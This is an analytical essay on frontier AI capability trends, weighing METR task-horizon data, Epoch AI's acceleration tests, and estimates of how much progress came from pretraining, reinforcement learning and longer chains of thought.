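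In March 2026 METR corrected its curve fitting, which had included a penalty that grew with the square of the steepness (β²) and so made every curve too shallow. For a strong agent, a shallow curve that still matches the tasks it usually passes crosses 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the agent's horizon. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less (METR, 2026). That is at most about a third of a doubling, which is small beside the five or six doublings since GPT-4o. In the results file that Poleg charts, which covers 26 models up to April 2026, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, almost the same rate as before the correction.

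The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can no longer measure the strongest models well. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts this to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems that Opus 4.6 solved far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. Correcting for noise in the estimated task lengths might also lower the 12-hour figure by a quarter or more, but METR is very unsure how large this correction should be.

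In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The last readings before that were well below the limit; *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists METR's values as 342 minutes for GPT-5.4 and 384 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The May update had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, two of the stronger models on ProLong, so nobody could compare depth and horizon for them.

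Most of these problems at the top of the range don't affect the timing question. METR found that noise in task lengths had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. For 2025 models, the shortage of tasks in the middle of the range is a bigger concern. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at tasks of two to four hours, and those failures pulled its estimated horizon down to just under an hour.

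### Epoch's contest between eight curves

The most careful test for a change of pace is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used four measures: METR's horizons on the expanded suite; Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index Epoch built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

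Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. For METR's horizon, which was fitted on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. A third allowed one break, at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a slight upward bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

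A flexible curve will always fit past data more closely than a straight line, so Epoch scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. For METR's series, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions for the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the end of the data, choosing the curve with the lowest average error. The main conclusions held when Epoch dropped any one model or a block of data, and when it used different rules for choosing models.

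Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on METR's time horizons, the Capabilities Index and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across all three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

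This is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that reasoning training was the cause. After 2024 nearly every record-setting model was a reasoning model, so sorting models by type is almost the same as sorting them by date. Only non-reasoning models released after o1-preview could separate the two, and few of those are strong. Laboratories also put their best efforts into reasoning models from then on, so the others may have improved slowly partly because they received less effort. Epoch acknowledges that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation spent while answering, and long chains of thought all arrived within a few months of each other.

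WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no external tools. Epoch suggests that laboratories have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break in the trend.

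If WeirdML shows no speedup because laboratories didn't train for it, that counts against the claim. Better deduction should help a model write working code within five attempts, so a general improvement in deduction should have appeared on WeirdML too. A gain confined to the kinds of work that laboratories train on looks more like the result of practice on agent tasks. If a year of earlier data is too short to reveal a speedup, WeirdML is no evidence either way. The short record is enough to explain the exception, so the exception deserves only modest weight.

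### A bend before o1-preview?

An informal breakpoint analysis of METR's record-setting models dated the speedup awkwardly early. The analyst fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to the logarithm of the horizon. The bent line did better on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favors a close fit but penalizes extra parameters. To test how much the date of the bend depended on which models were included, the analyst removed a random fifth of them and refitted, a few thousand times. The median bend was in late April 2024, and half fell between late February and early May of that year. The earliest 5% were at the start of 2023 or before.

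The median is more than four months before o1-preview, and several models without a reasoning phase lie on the faster part of the line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) fits a statistical model of task difficulty and model ability to the expanded suite and gets a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). When Moss adds METR's older results, the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce a visible kink that a single smooth trend doesn't fit well. Judging by eye, he thought a line with a break around the time of o1 suited METR's original graphs better than a straight line, but he did not fit one to check.

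Epoch AI had earlier found that growth in its Capabilities Index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, just after o1-preview's release. Two analyses of METR's series therefore date the speed-up about six months apart. They also differ on its size, since a 40% faster pace would only shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months.

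Part of the conflict may come from the shape of the fitted line. A line with one bend can't jump. Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months until o1-preview, rose at once by $J$ doublings, and then doubled every 4 months. Anyone who extends the faster line backwards will find that it meets the slower one before the jump, by

$$\Delta = \frac{J}{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{7}} \approx 9.3\,J \text{ months}$$

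A jump $J$ of about half a doubling, or roughly 40%, is enough to move the bend from mid-September back to late April. Epoch's best fit does include a one-off jump, so a bend in April is compatible with a real change in September.

Whether METR's series contains that jump depends heavily on whether o1-preview is compared with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If task horizons doubled every 7 months, GPT-4o's 9.2 minutes in May would have grown to about 14 by September. o1-preview reached about 22, roughly 60% more. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18 minutes in June would have grown to about 24 by September, so by that comparison o1-preview shows no jump.

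Reinforcement learning may have preceded long chains of thought, which could explain the early break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually strong at software engineering for its time, leading some people to suspect that Anthropic had trained it by reinforcement learning on code. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training for outsiders to check. DeepSeek had already published the group-comparison method that it later used for R1-Zero, so the technique was available in 2024.

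This reply keeps a role for reinforcement learning but weakens the case for chain of thought, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't write thousands of reasoning tokens before answering. If training on code lengthened its horizon anyway, the acceleration began with something closer to agent-specific training, and long reasoning contributed later.

The analyst later fitted separate lines for models with and without a built-in chain of thought, this time including models that had not set records. The analyst thought the result looked like good evidence that chain of thought was responsible, though laboratories might have started using far more compute for reinforcement learning at the same time. The same confounding of model type with release date weakens Epoch's result.

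### What the timing dispute is worth

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of 7 months since 2019, possibly shortening to 4 months in 2024. Over the 15 months from o1-preview to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, those rates lead to very different places:

$$2^{15/7} \approx 4.4 \qquad\qquad 2^{15/4} \approx 13$$

An agent that started with a 20-minute horizon would reach about an hour and a half at the slower pace and four and a half hours at the faster one, a threefold difference (1.6 doublings). GPT-5.2's measured horizon was 352 minutes, nearly six hours.

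At the faster pace, horizons double 3.75 times in those 15 months, but 2.1 of those doublings would have happened at the old pace. Even if reasoning training caused the entire acceleration, it would account for less than half of the growth in horizons. If the acceleration began in April rather than September, another half a doubling would be attributable to whatever came before o1-preview. Whether reasoning training could have started the acceleration or only sustained it also depends on the start date.

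But the old pace might not have continued. The 7-month figure averages over the years since GPT-2, and growth just before the change was much slower. On the expanded suite, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, roughly half a doubling in 14 months. If that slower pace would have continued without new methods, something new accounts for about 3.2 of the 3.75 doublings. Both models' horizons are uncertain by a factor of two, so the slowdown may be mostly noise. Still, the choice of baseline changes the estimate by about 1.6 doublings, three times as much as the dispute about the date.

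### METR's own explanation

When Kwa, West and colleagues at METR first published the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they thought the main drivers were greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better logical reasoning and tool use, rather than long reasoning alone. They were explaining growth since 2019 and wrote in March 2025, before o3 came out, so their account doesn't explain the later acceleration.

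Each item on their list also has more than one possible cause. A model could learn to notice its mistakes through reasoning training or through practice in repairing code. Better logical reasoning is the item closest to deduction depth, and Kwa and colleagues name it as one of several contributors. Better tool use points more towards agent-specific training or better scaffolds.

How agents fail complicates the emphasis on reliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data, where an agent's repeated attempts at one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If only task length and chance mattered, that figure would have been about 60%.

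Random slips should produce far more mixed results than this, because an agent that makes occasional careless errors will succeed at a task on some attempts and fail on others. Consistent failure suggests that the agent lacks something the task requires, so part of the growth in horizons must have come from agents becoming able to do new tasks, as well as from making fewer slips.

Limited deduction could well be what stops agents from completing the longest tasks. METR excludes work that people could simply divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical multi-hour task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that you can understand only if you remember what you've already tried. Deeper deduction would help an agent work out why the last fix failed. But an agent can also get stuck because it has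 lost track of its earlier attempts or doesn't know the software it is repairing.

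## How much of the gain comes from pretraining, from reinforcement learning and from longer thinking?

Researchers can estimate how much each change contributed by comparing a reasoning model with the model its developer probably started from, and working out what else would have produced the same gain. This is more direct than comparing release dates, because the changes arrived within months of each other. Researchers have made such comparisons for a few early reasoning models, but mostly with maths and science questions, which are only a proxy for deduction depth and a poorer one for task horizons.

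### The gain in units of pretraining compute

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how many times as much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain.

They started with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ that converts training compute into a benchmark score. Then they found the reasoning model's score $s$ on that curve, read off the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it, and divided by the compute $C$ that went into the non-reasoning model:

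$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) and a mock version of the AIME. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute spent on the original model, so the gain took little extra compute.

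The factor of ten is rough. Ho and Berg had few models to fit and had to guess which ones formed pairs; o3, for example, may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a few points of score correspond to a large multiple of compute, so small errors in the score greatly change the estimated gain.

Reasoning models also did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection. They showed little improvement on GeoBench, where a model has to work out where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Ten times more pretraining would presumably have helped a little with those too, so reasoning training was not a full substitute for a bigger model.

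### Better thinking and longer thinking

The compute-equivalent gain combines the effect of training with the effect of the extra tokens the trained model writes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the two because the same weights can answer with or without extended thinking. Ho and Berg assumed that Anthropic made it by applying reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They credited training with the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking, and longer thinking with the further improvement from turning extended thinking on. Each contributed about half, and because the gains multiply, a tenfold gain would split into two factors of about 3.2.

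Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the same data and made the same assumption about the base model, but he arrived at a different split. Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, plotted each version's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different thinking budgets fell close to a straight line. He extended that line back to $n_0$, the output length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the height of the line there with the score $s_0$ that Claude 3.5 actually got. If $g(n)$ is the height of the line at $n$ tokens and $n_1$ is the longest output, then

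$$g(n_1) - s_0 = \underbrace{\big[g(n_0) - s_0\big]}_{\text{gain at equal length}} + \underbrace{\big[g(n_1) - g(n_0)\big]}_{\text{gain from longer output}}$$

His results, in percentage points, were:

| | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

If Anthropic had started from something better than the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, part of the gain at equal length would have come from that better starting point. As Ord notes, this would strengthen his conclusion that most of the gain came from longer output. But if Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet by reinforcement learning on code, as some people suspected, the comparison could understate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because it leaves out whatever that earlier training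 added.

Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even without extended thinking. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty but include the resulting gain in the half they attribute to training, while Ord attributes it to longer output.

On MATH level 5, the longest outputs were about 30 times the length of Claude 3.5's, and longer output added 28 points, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase in length. At that rate, writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. Crediting those points to training instead of longer output gives training 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or roughly 34% to 44%, which is not far from Ho and Berg's half. On mock AIME, the same adjustment raises training's share from 8% to somewhere between 27% and 38%.

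Some of the remaining difference comes from the units, because Ho and Berg split a multiple of compute and Ord splits percentage points. Suppose training improves a model's score from 5% to 20%, and longer thinking then improves it from 20% to 55%. On a standard S-shaped curve, the two improvements take almost the same multiple of compute, so each accounts for about half of the gain. In percentage points, training accounts for 15 of the 50, or 30%.

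Ord's estimate of the gain at equal length is also an extrapolation, since no version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers as short as Claude 3.5's. On mock AIME, the extended line comes close to zero, and a straight line soon fails there because scores can't be negative. Ord also tried S-shaped curves on mock AIME and still found that the gain at equal length was much smaller than the gain from longer output.

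Capping a reasoning model's output is not a reliable way to measure how much it gains from longer thinking. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a limit of 256 output tokens. The model scored 87.5% with thinking switched off and 18.0% with it on. The limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking answers, and the few that finished were all correct. With 2,048 tokens the two modes were level. The model did worse with thinking on at 256 tokens because it hadn't learned to fit its reasoning into so little space, not because thinking made it worse at arithmetic.

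### Longer thinking as an effect of training

The 28 points on MATH should also be credited to training if models without reasoning training could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, because they would then have gained neither the 28 points nor the 6. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use the longer chains productively. Both parts of the gain can therefore have the same cause, although his split is important for costs, because a laboratory pays for training once and for long answers every time.

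The grid puzzles in ZebraLogic give some idea of how much extra tokens help without this training. Lin and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 answers from GPT-4o, using roughly 17,000 tokens per puzzle, about three times what o1-preview wrote. The vote solved only about half as many puzzles as o1-preview. Voting over separate answers is a poor substitute for one long chain, in which later steps can build on earlier ones, so this comparison doesn't show what GPT-4o could have done with a single chain of 17,000 tokens. Without the training, though, GPT-4o didn't write chains that long.

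A training experiment in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) supports the same reading. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on maths with different limits on the length of the chain of thought, then tested them all with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The differences between the models stayed much the same as when each was tested under its own training limit, so they came mainly from training rather than from having too few tokens at test time. With a training limit of 4,096 tokens, the chains grew longer throughout training, whereas a tight limit led the model to answer with hardly any reasoning.

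Some researchers think reinforcement learning adds less than this suggests. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models catch up with their trained counterparts on maths when both get many attempts and one correct answer is enough. On this view, training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and reduces their variety. This matters for whether training creates new abilities, but less for deduction depth and task horizons, because both are based on how often a single attempt succeeds. A model that used to find a proof once in a hundred attempts and now finds it every time has gained depth.

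A laboratory can also get long chains of thought without doing any reinforcement learning itself, by training a model to imitate reasoning that another model wrote. The imitating model can then benefit from longer thinking even though its own training included no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still contributed indirectly if the other model acquired its reasoning that way.

### What does more reinforcement learning buy?

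The split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerns the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Laboratories then used far more reinforcement learning, and *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) tries to estimate the gain from that increase. It relies on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on AIME against reinforcement learning compute, and the other plots it against test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of 100.

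Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while more test-time computation raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time computation, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes from this that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves accuracy as much as 100 times more test-time computation.

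Ord's figure is sensitive to rounding. If each hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning adds exactly 33 points, a little more than half of the climb from 20% to 80%, the full climb would take about 4,300 times more reinforcement learning. In a later OpenAI chart, which comes closer to Ord's figure, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and o3.

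Ord also compared how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. o3 received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, both on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The same relationship would hold if GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord infers that increase from the pattern, so the GPT-5 result doesn't independently confirm it. OpenAI may also have changed much else between the models.

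On these figures, reinforcement learning improved models with little extra compute only because it started from such a small base. If it added 1% to the compute used to train o1, a tenfold increase for o3 still added only 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

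Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought. But it had little confidence in the figure of 10,000, because the figure rests on a handful of data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' axes. Ord's paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a labelled copy of the o1 charts that confirms the factor of 100. This resolves the problem with the axes, but there are still few data points. Epoch also pointed out that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

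Epoch also objected that Ord treats long answers as a lasting expense, when the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three.

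Token counts are more useful than prices for working out what caused the gains. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini with about an eighth of the output tokens, so something other than longer thinking had improved in the eight months between the two models. The improvement could have come from reinforcement learning, pretraining or both.

Epoch also says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time computation. Epoch gives no figures for this, but it would fit METR's data, in which an agent tends to either fail a task on every attempt or succeed on every attempt. The claim also limits what Ord's maths results can show about agents, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved smoothly on those benchmarks as it wrote more.

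### Would a larger pretraining run have done as well?

GPT-4.5 is the best available test of whether larger pretraining, rather than reasoning training, could explain the gains. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model, without reasoning training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), it received supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as GPT-4o had, along with some new supervision techniques. Its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

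METR estimated GPT-4.5's task horizon at around 30 minutes. GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes on METR's original suite and o1's about 39, so GPT-4.5 covered 1.7 of the 2.1 doublings between them without reasoning training. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-4o's level, they would have reached about 24 minutes by GPT-4.5's release. Larger pretraining therefore looks able to keep growth at roughly the old pace, at least for one more model.

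The 30-minute figure is weak evidence on its own, though. METR had seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5, described its experiments as quick, and used a scaffold designed for o1. The usual error, a factor of two in either direction, is larger than the difference between GPT-4.5 and o1. The new supervision techniques may also have contributed, so the gain can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

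OpenAI's own agent tests gave mixed results. The table compares GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's deep research agent, which uses a reasoning model also trained to browse the web and use tools. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed or, for MLE-bench, the percentage of machine-learning competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal.

| | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
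| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real code) | 38 | 68 |
| OpenAI's tasks in a terminal | 40 | 78 |
| MLE-bench | 11 | 11 |
| SWE-Lancer, writing code | 20 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer, choosing between proposals | 44 | 51 |

OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by only 2 to 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.5 equalled o1 on MLE-bench and did slightly better than o1 on SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance jobs. So a model with much more pretraining could match an early reasoning model on some agent work. Deep research scored far higher on most of the tests, but its lead could come from its training with tools as easily as from its reasoning.

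Pretraining doesn't seem to have stopped working. tmychow fitted a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its compute would predict. OpenAI may still have been disappointed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller October Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If he is right, neither larger pretraining nor reasoning training explains Sonnet's advantage, since Sonnet was smaller and neither model was a reasoning model, so Anthropic must have done something else that helped with code.

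There is much less evidence for deduction. Nobody appears to have published a depth score for GPT-4.5. OpenAI credits longer reasoning with progress on logic problems and larger pretraining with better knowledge and fewer false statements, but this is a description of its strategy, not a test result. The nearest substitute is Llama-3.1-405B, the very large model without reasoning training, which did no better than GPT-4o on ZebraLogic's harder grids. However, a single model from another company is a poor substitute for GPT-4.5.

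GPT-5 is stronger evidence that larger pretraining doesn't explain the later growth in horizons. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5's horizon on METR's original suite was 138 minutes, more than four times GPT-4.5's. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, yet horizons on the same suite doubled about four times from GPT-4 to o3.

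Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages that come after pretraining. Until about September 2024, laboratories typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In Epoch's illustration, $2 million of new-style post-training on top of a $20 million pretraining run does as well as $2 million of old-style post-training on top of a $200 million run. This tenfold gain is the one Ho and Berg estimated from maths and science questions, not a second measurement.

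These estimates cover only compute, but a laboratory can also improve pretraining with better data or a more efficient method. OpenAI might have used a larger model to write training material for GPT-5, which would then have benefited from pretraining compute that isn't included in its total. Epoch's "post-training" also includes practice on agent tasks as well as reasoning training. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against raw pretraining compute as the cause of the longer horizons, but it isn't evidence for reasoning training over agent-specific training.

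### The base model as a precondition

GPT-4o had a modest base model and no reasoning training, o1 probably had a similar base with reasoning training, and GPT-4.5 had a large base without it. None of the three combines a large base with reasoning training, so comparing them can't show whether the gains from pretraining and reasoning training simply add up or strengthen each other. Epoch suggests that applying the new post-training to GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage with rivals close behind.

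Smaller experiments suggest that pretraining and reinforcement learning strengthen each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) derives a scaling law that covers both stages. Models that predicted text better after pretraining earned higher rewards after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster as reinforcement learning increased. Reinforcement learning had a more direct effect on success in a single attempt, while the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts depended more on pretraining. This fits the finding that base models catch up with reinforcement-trained models when they get enough attempts.

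The content of pretraining matters as well as its amount. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on Qwen and Llama models when training data are scarce or rewards are unreliable. On maths and science, Qwen kept improving and generalised to new problems, while Llama quickly reached its best training score and generalised poorly. Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests it was memorising.

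The researchers then gave Llama additional pretraining on maths, and it began to respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did. They had changed the pretraining but not the model family, so this is good evidence that pretraining made the difference. Qwen had the same trouble as Llama on graph problems, which its pretraining had not prepared it for.

A stronger base model can also gain more from longer thinking. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open reasoning models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it gained about five times as much from each extra token. But on τ²-bench, where an agent uses tools to help a customer, the smaller model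 gained at least as much per token as the larger one.

In a comparison of many models, those trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, and those trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. (Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but his token counts give a factor of about 14.) The groups also differ in age and training method, so the two gpt-oss models make a better controlled comparison.

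In the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it fails. A weak base model will fail every attempt at more questions, so it will learn from fewer of them. If pretraining determines how much reinforcement learning can achieve in this way, the gain can't be divided into fixed percentages for each. A strong model could lose most of its gain without reasoning training, even though the same training might have done little for a weak one.

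### Splits on deduction and agent tasks

Ord's percentages may not apply to other kinds of work, because methods that improve a model's maths may improve its programming less. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra led all other models on its index of maths benchmarks, but scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167 on its software engineering index.

For deduction, the closest thing to a split comes from Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*. The benchmark has 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, such as sudoku and slitherlink, in which the solver draws a loop around a grid. Each has a single solution, which takes a chain of deductions to find, though Waugh does not control the depth. GPT-5.2 had to give its complete solution in one answer, at five levels of reasoning effort:

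| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 0.33% | 2.3% | 9.3% | 20.7% | 27.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% without extended thinking and 27.3% with it. For both models, nearly all of the success on these puzzles depends on thinking at length, an even larger share than Ord found on mock AIME. But each model has the same weights at every thinking level, so we can't tell from these results how much reinforcement learning contributed. To measure that, Waugh would need to test a version of each model from before reasoning training, allowing it the same number of tokens.

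Some models can do this thinking over several steps rather than in a single answer. On 30 of the puzzles, Waugh let models make one move at a time and check the board for broken rules. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 30% of them this way, up from none in a single answer. GPT-5.2 with no reasoning effort solved none either way.

Agents often use extra tokens for more actions rather than longer chains of thought. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, up to a thousand times the usual allowance. They capped the reasoning before each action at 16,000 tokens, so most of the extra tokens went on further actions and repeated submissions. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual allowance on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, but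 rose much less on other benchmarks.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 with the same scaffold and budgets. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so their gains didn't come only from using more tokens. But all six were reasoning models and differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

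Splits of this kind are also harder to make for long tasks, because longer tasks tend to use more tokens anyway. Suppose one agent uses 50,000 tokens on a task that takes a person 10 minutes, and its successor uses 400,000 tokens on one that takes 80 minutes. The successor uses eight times as many tokens, but both use 5,000 per minute of human work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a gain should be attributed to more computation only if computation has increased relative to the human cost of the task. Its author suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such an increase, but he illustrates the argument with invented data. If he is right, applying Ord's method to task horizons without adjusting for task size would greatly overstate the gain from longer thinking.

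*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a comparison close to Ord's, but uses DeepSWE, a benchmark that tests agents on software engineering. It compares a model after supervised training with three later versions from its reinforcement learning. The later versions scored higher at similar output lengths and matched the earlier version's score with fewer tokens. They also kept improving at larger reasoning budgets. Both of the gains that Ord found on maths appear here, though the report does not show how many points each contributed. The developers penalised long answers during training, so the gain at equal length may partly reflect their effort to make the model concise.

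## What happens to each measure when the chain of thought is cut?

If written reasoning made task horizons grow faster, horizons should grow more slowly when models can't write out their reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks covering subjects including maths, coding, knowledge and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing reasoning before they answered.

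The team then fitted the same kind of curve as METR and found a 50% horizon of about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Horizons without a chain of thought have doubled every 373 days since 2019. Ward and colleagues give a doubling time of 182 days for METR's agents, which could write freely, though METR put it at about seven months. At these rates, horizons double about three times in three years without written reasoning and five or six times with it.

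Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without relying on how long humans take. They had o3-mini attempt each question eight times and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens that led to a correct answer. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens. The horizon by this measure also grows slowly, doubling every 437 days (341 to 571).

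According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from reasoning that models write out. This claim is stronger than the data support. The 95% interval for the 373-day doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes both figures for METR's agents. When Ward and colleagues split the questions by subject, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than METR's, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

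The two trends also come from different tasks. METR's are mostly software jobs in which an agent runs commands and sees the results, while most of the Redwood questions need only a short answer. On METR's tasks, an agent that wrote no reasoning would still get dozens of chances to try something and learn from the result, so the gap between the trends combines the effects of written reasoning and of working in many steps. Adding longer answers and agent tasks to the Redwood set left its doubling time roughly the same, but the added tasks were not METR's.

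The two studies also measured human time differently. METR timed people with relevant expertise on most of its tasks. Ward and colleagues had human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and for the rest asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would take. A language model may well underestimate the time for questions that language models find easy. The doubling time stayed about the same when they used only measured times, which supports their estimate of the pace of growth more than it supports the 3-minute figure.

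If the trends did diverge soon after GPT-4, reasoning training can't have started the divergence, because o1-preview came out 18 months after GPT-4. Agents were already writing plans between commands in 2023. But the study covers only 14 models over seven years, so it can't date the divergence that precisely.

### Adding up a list of numbers

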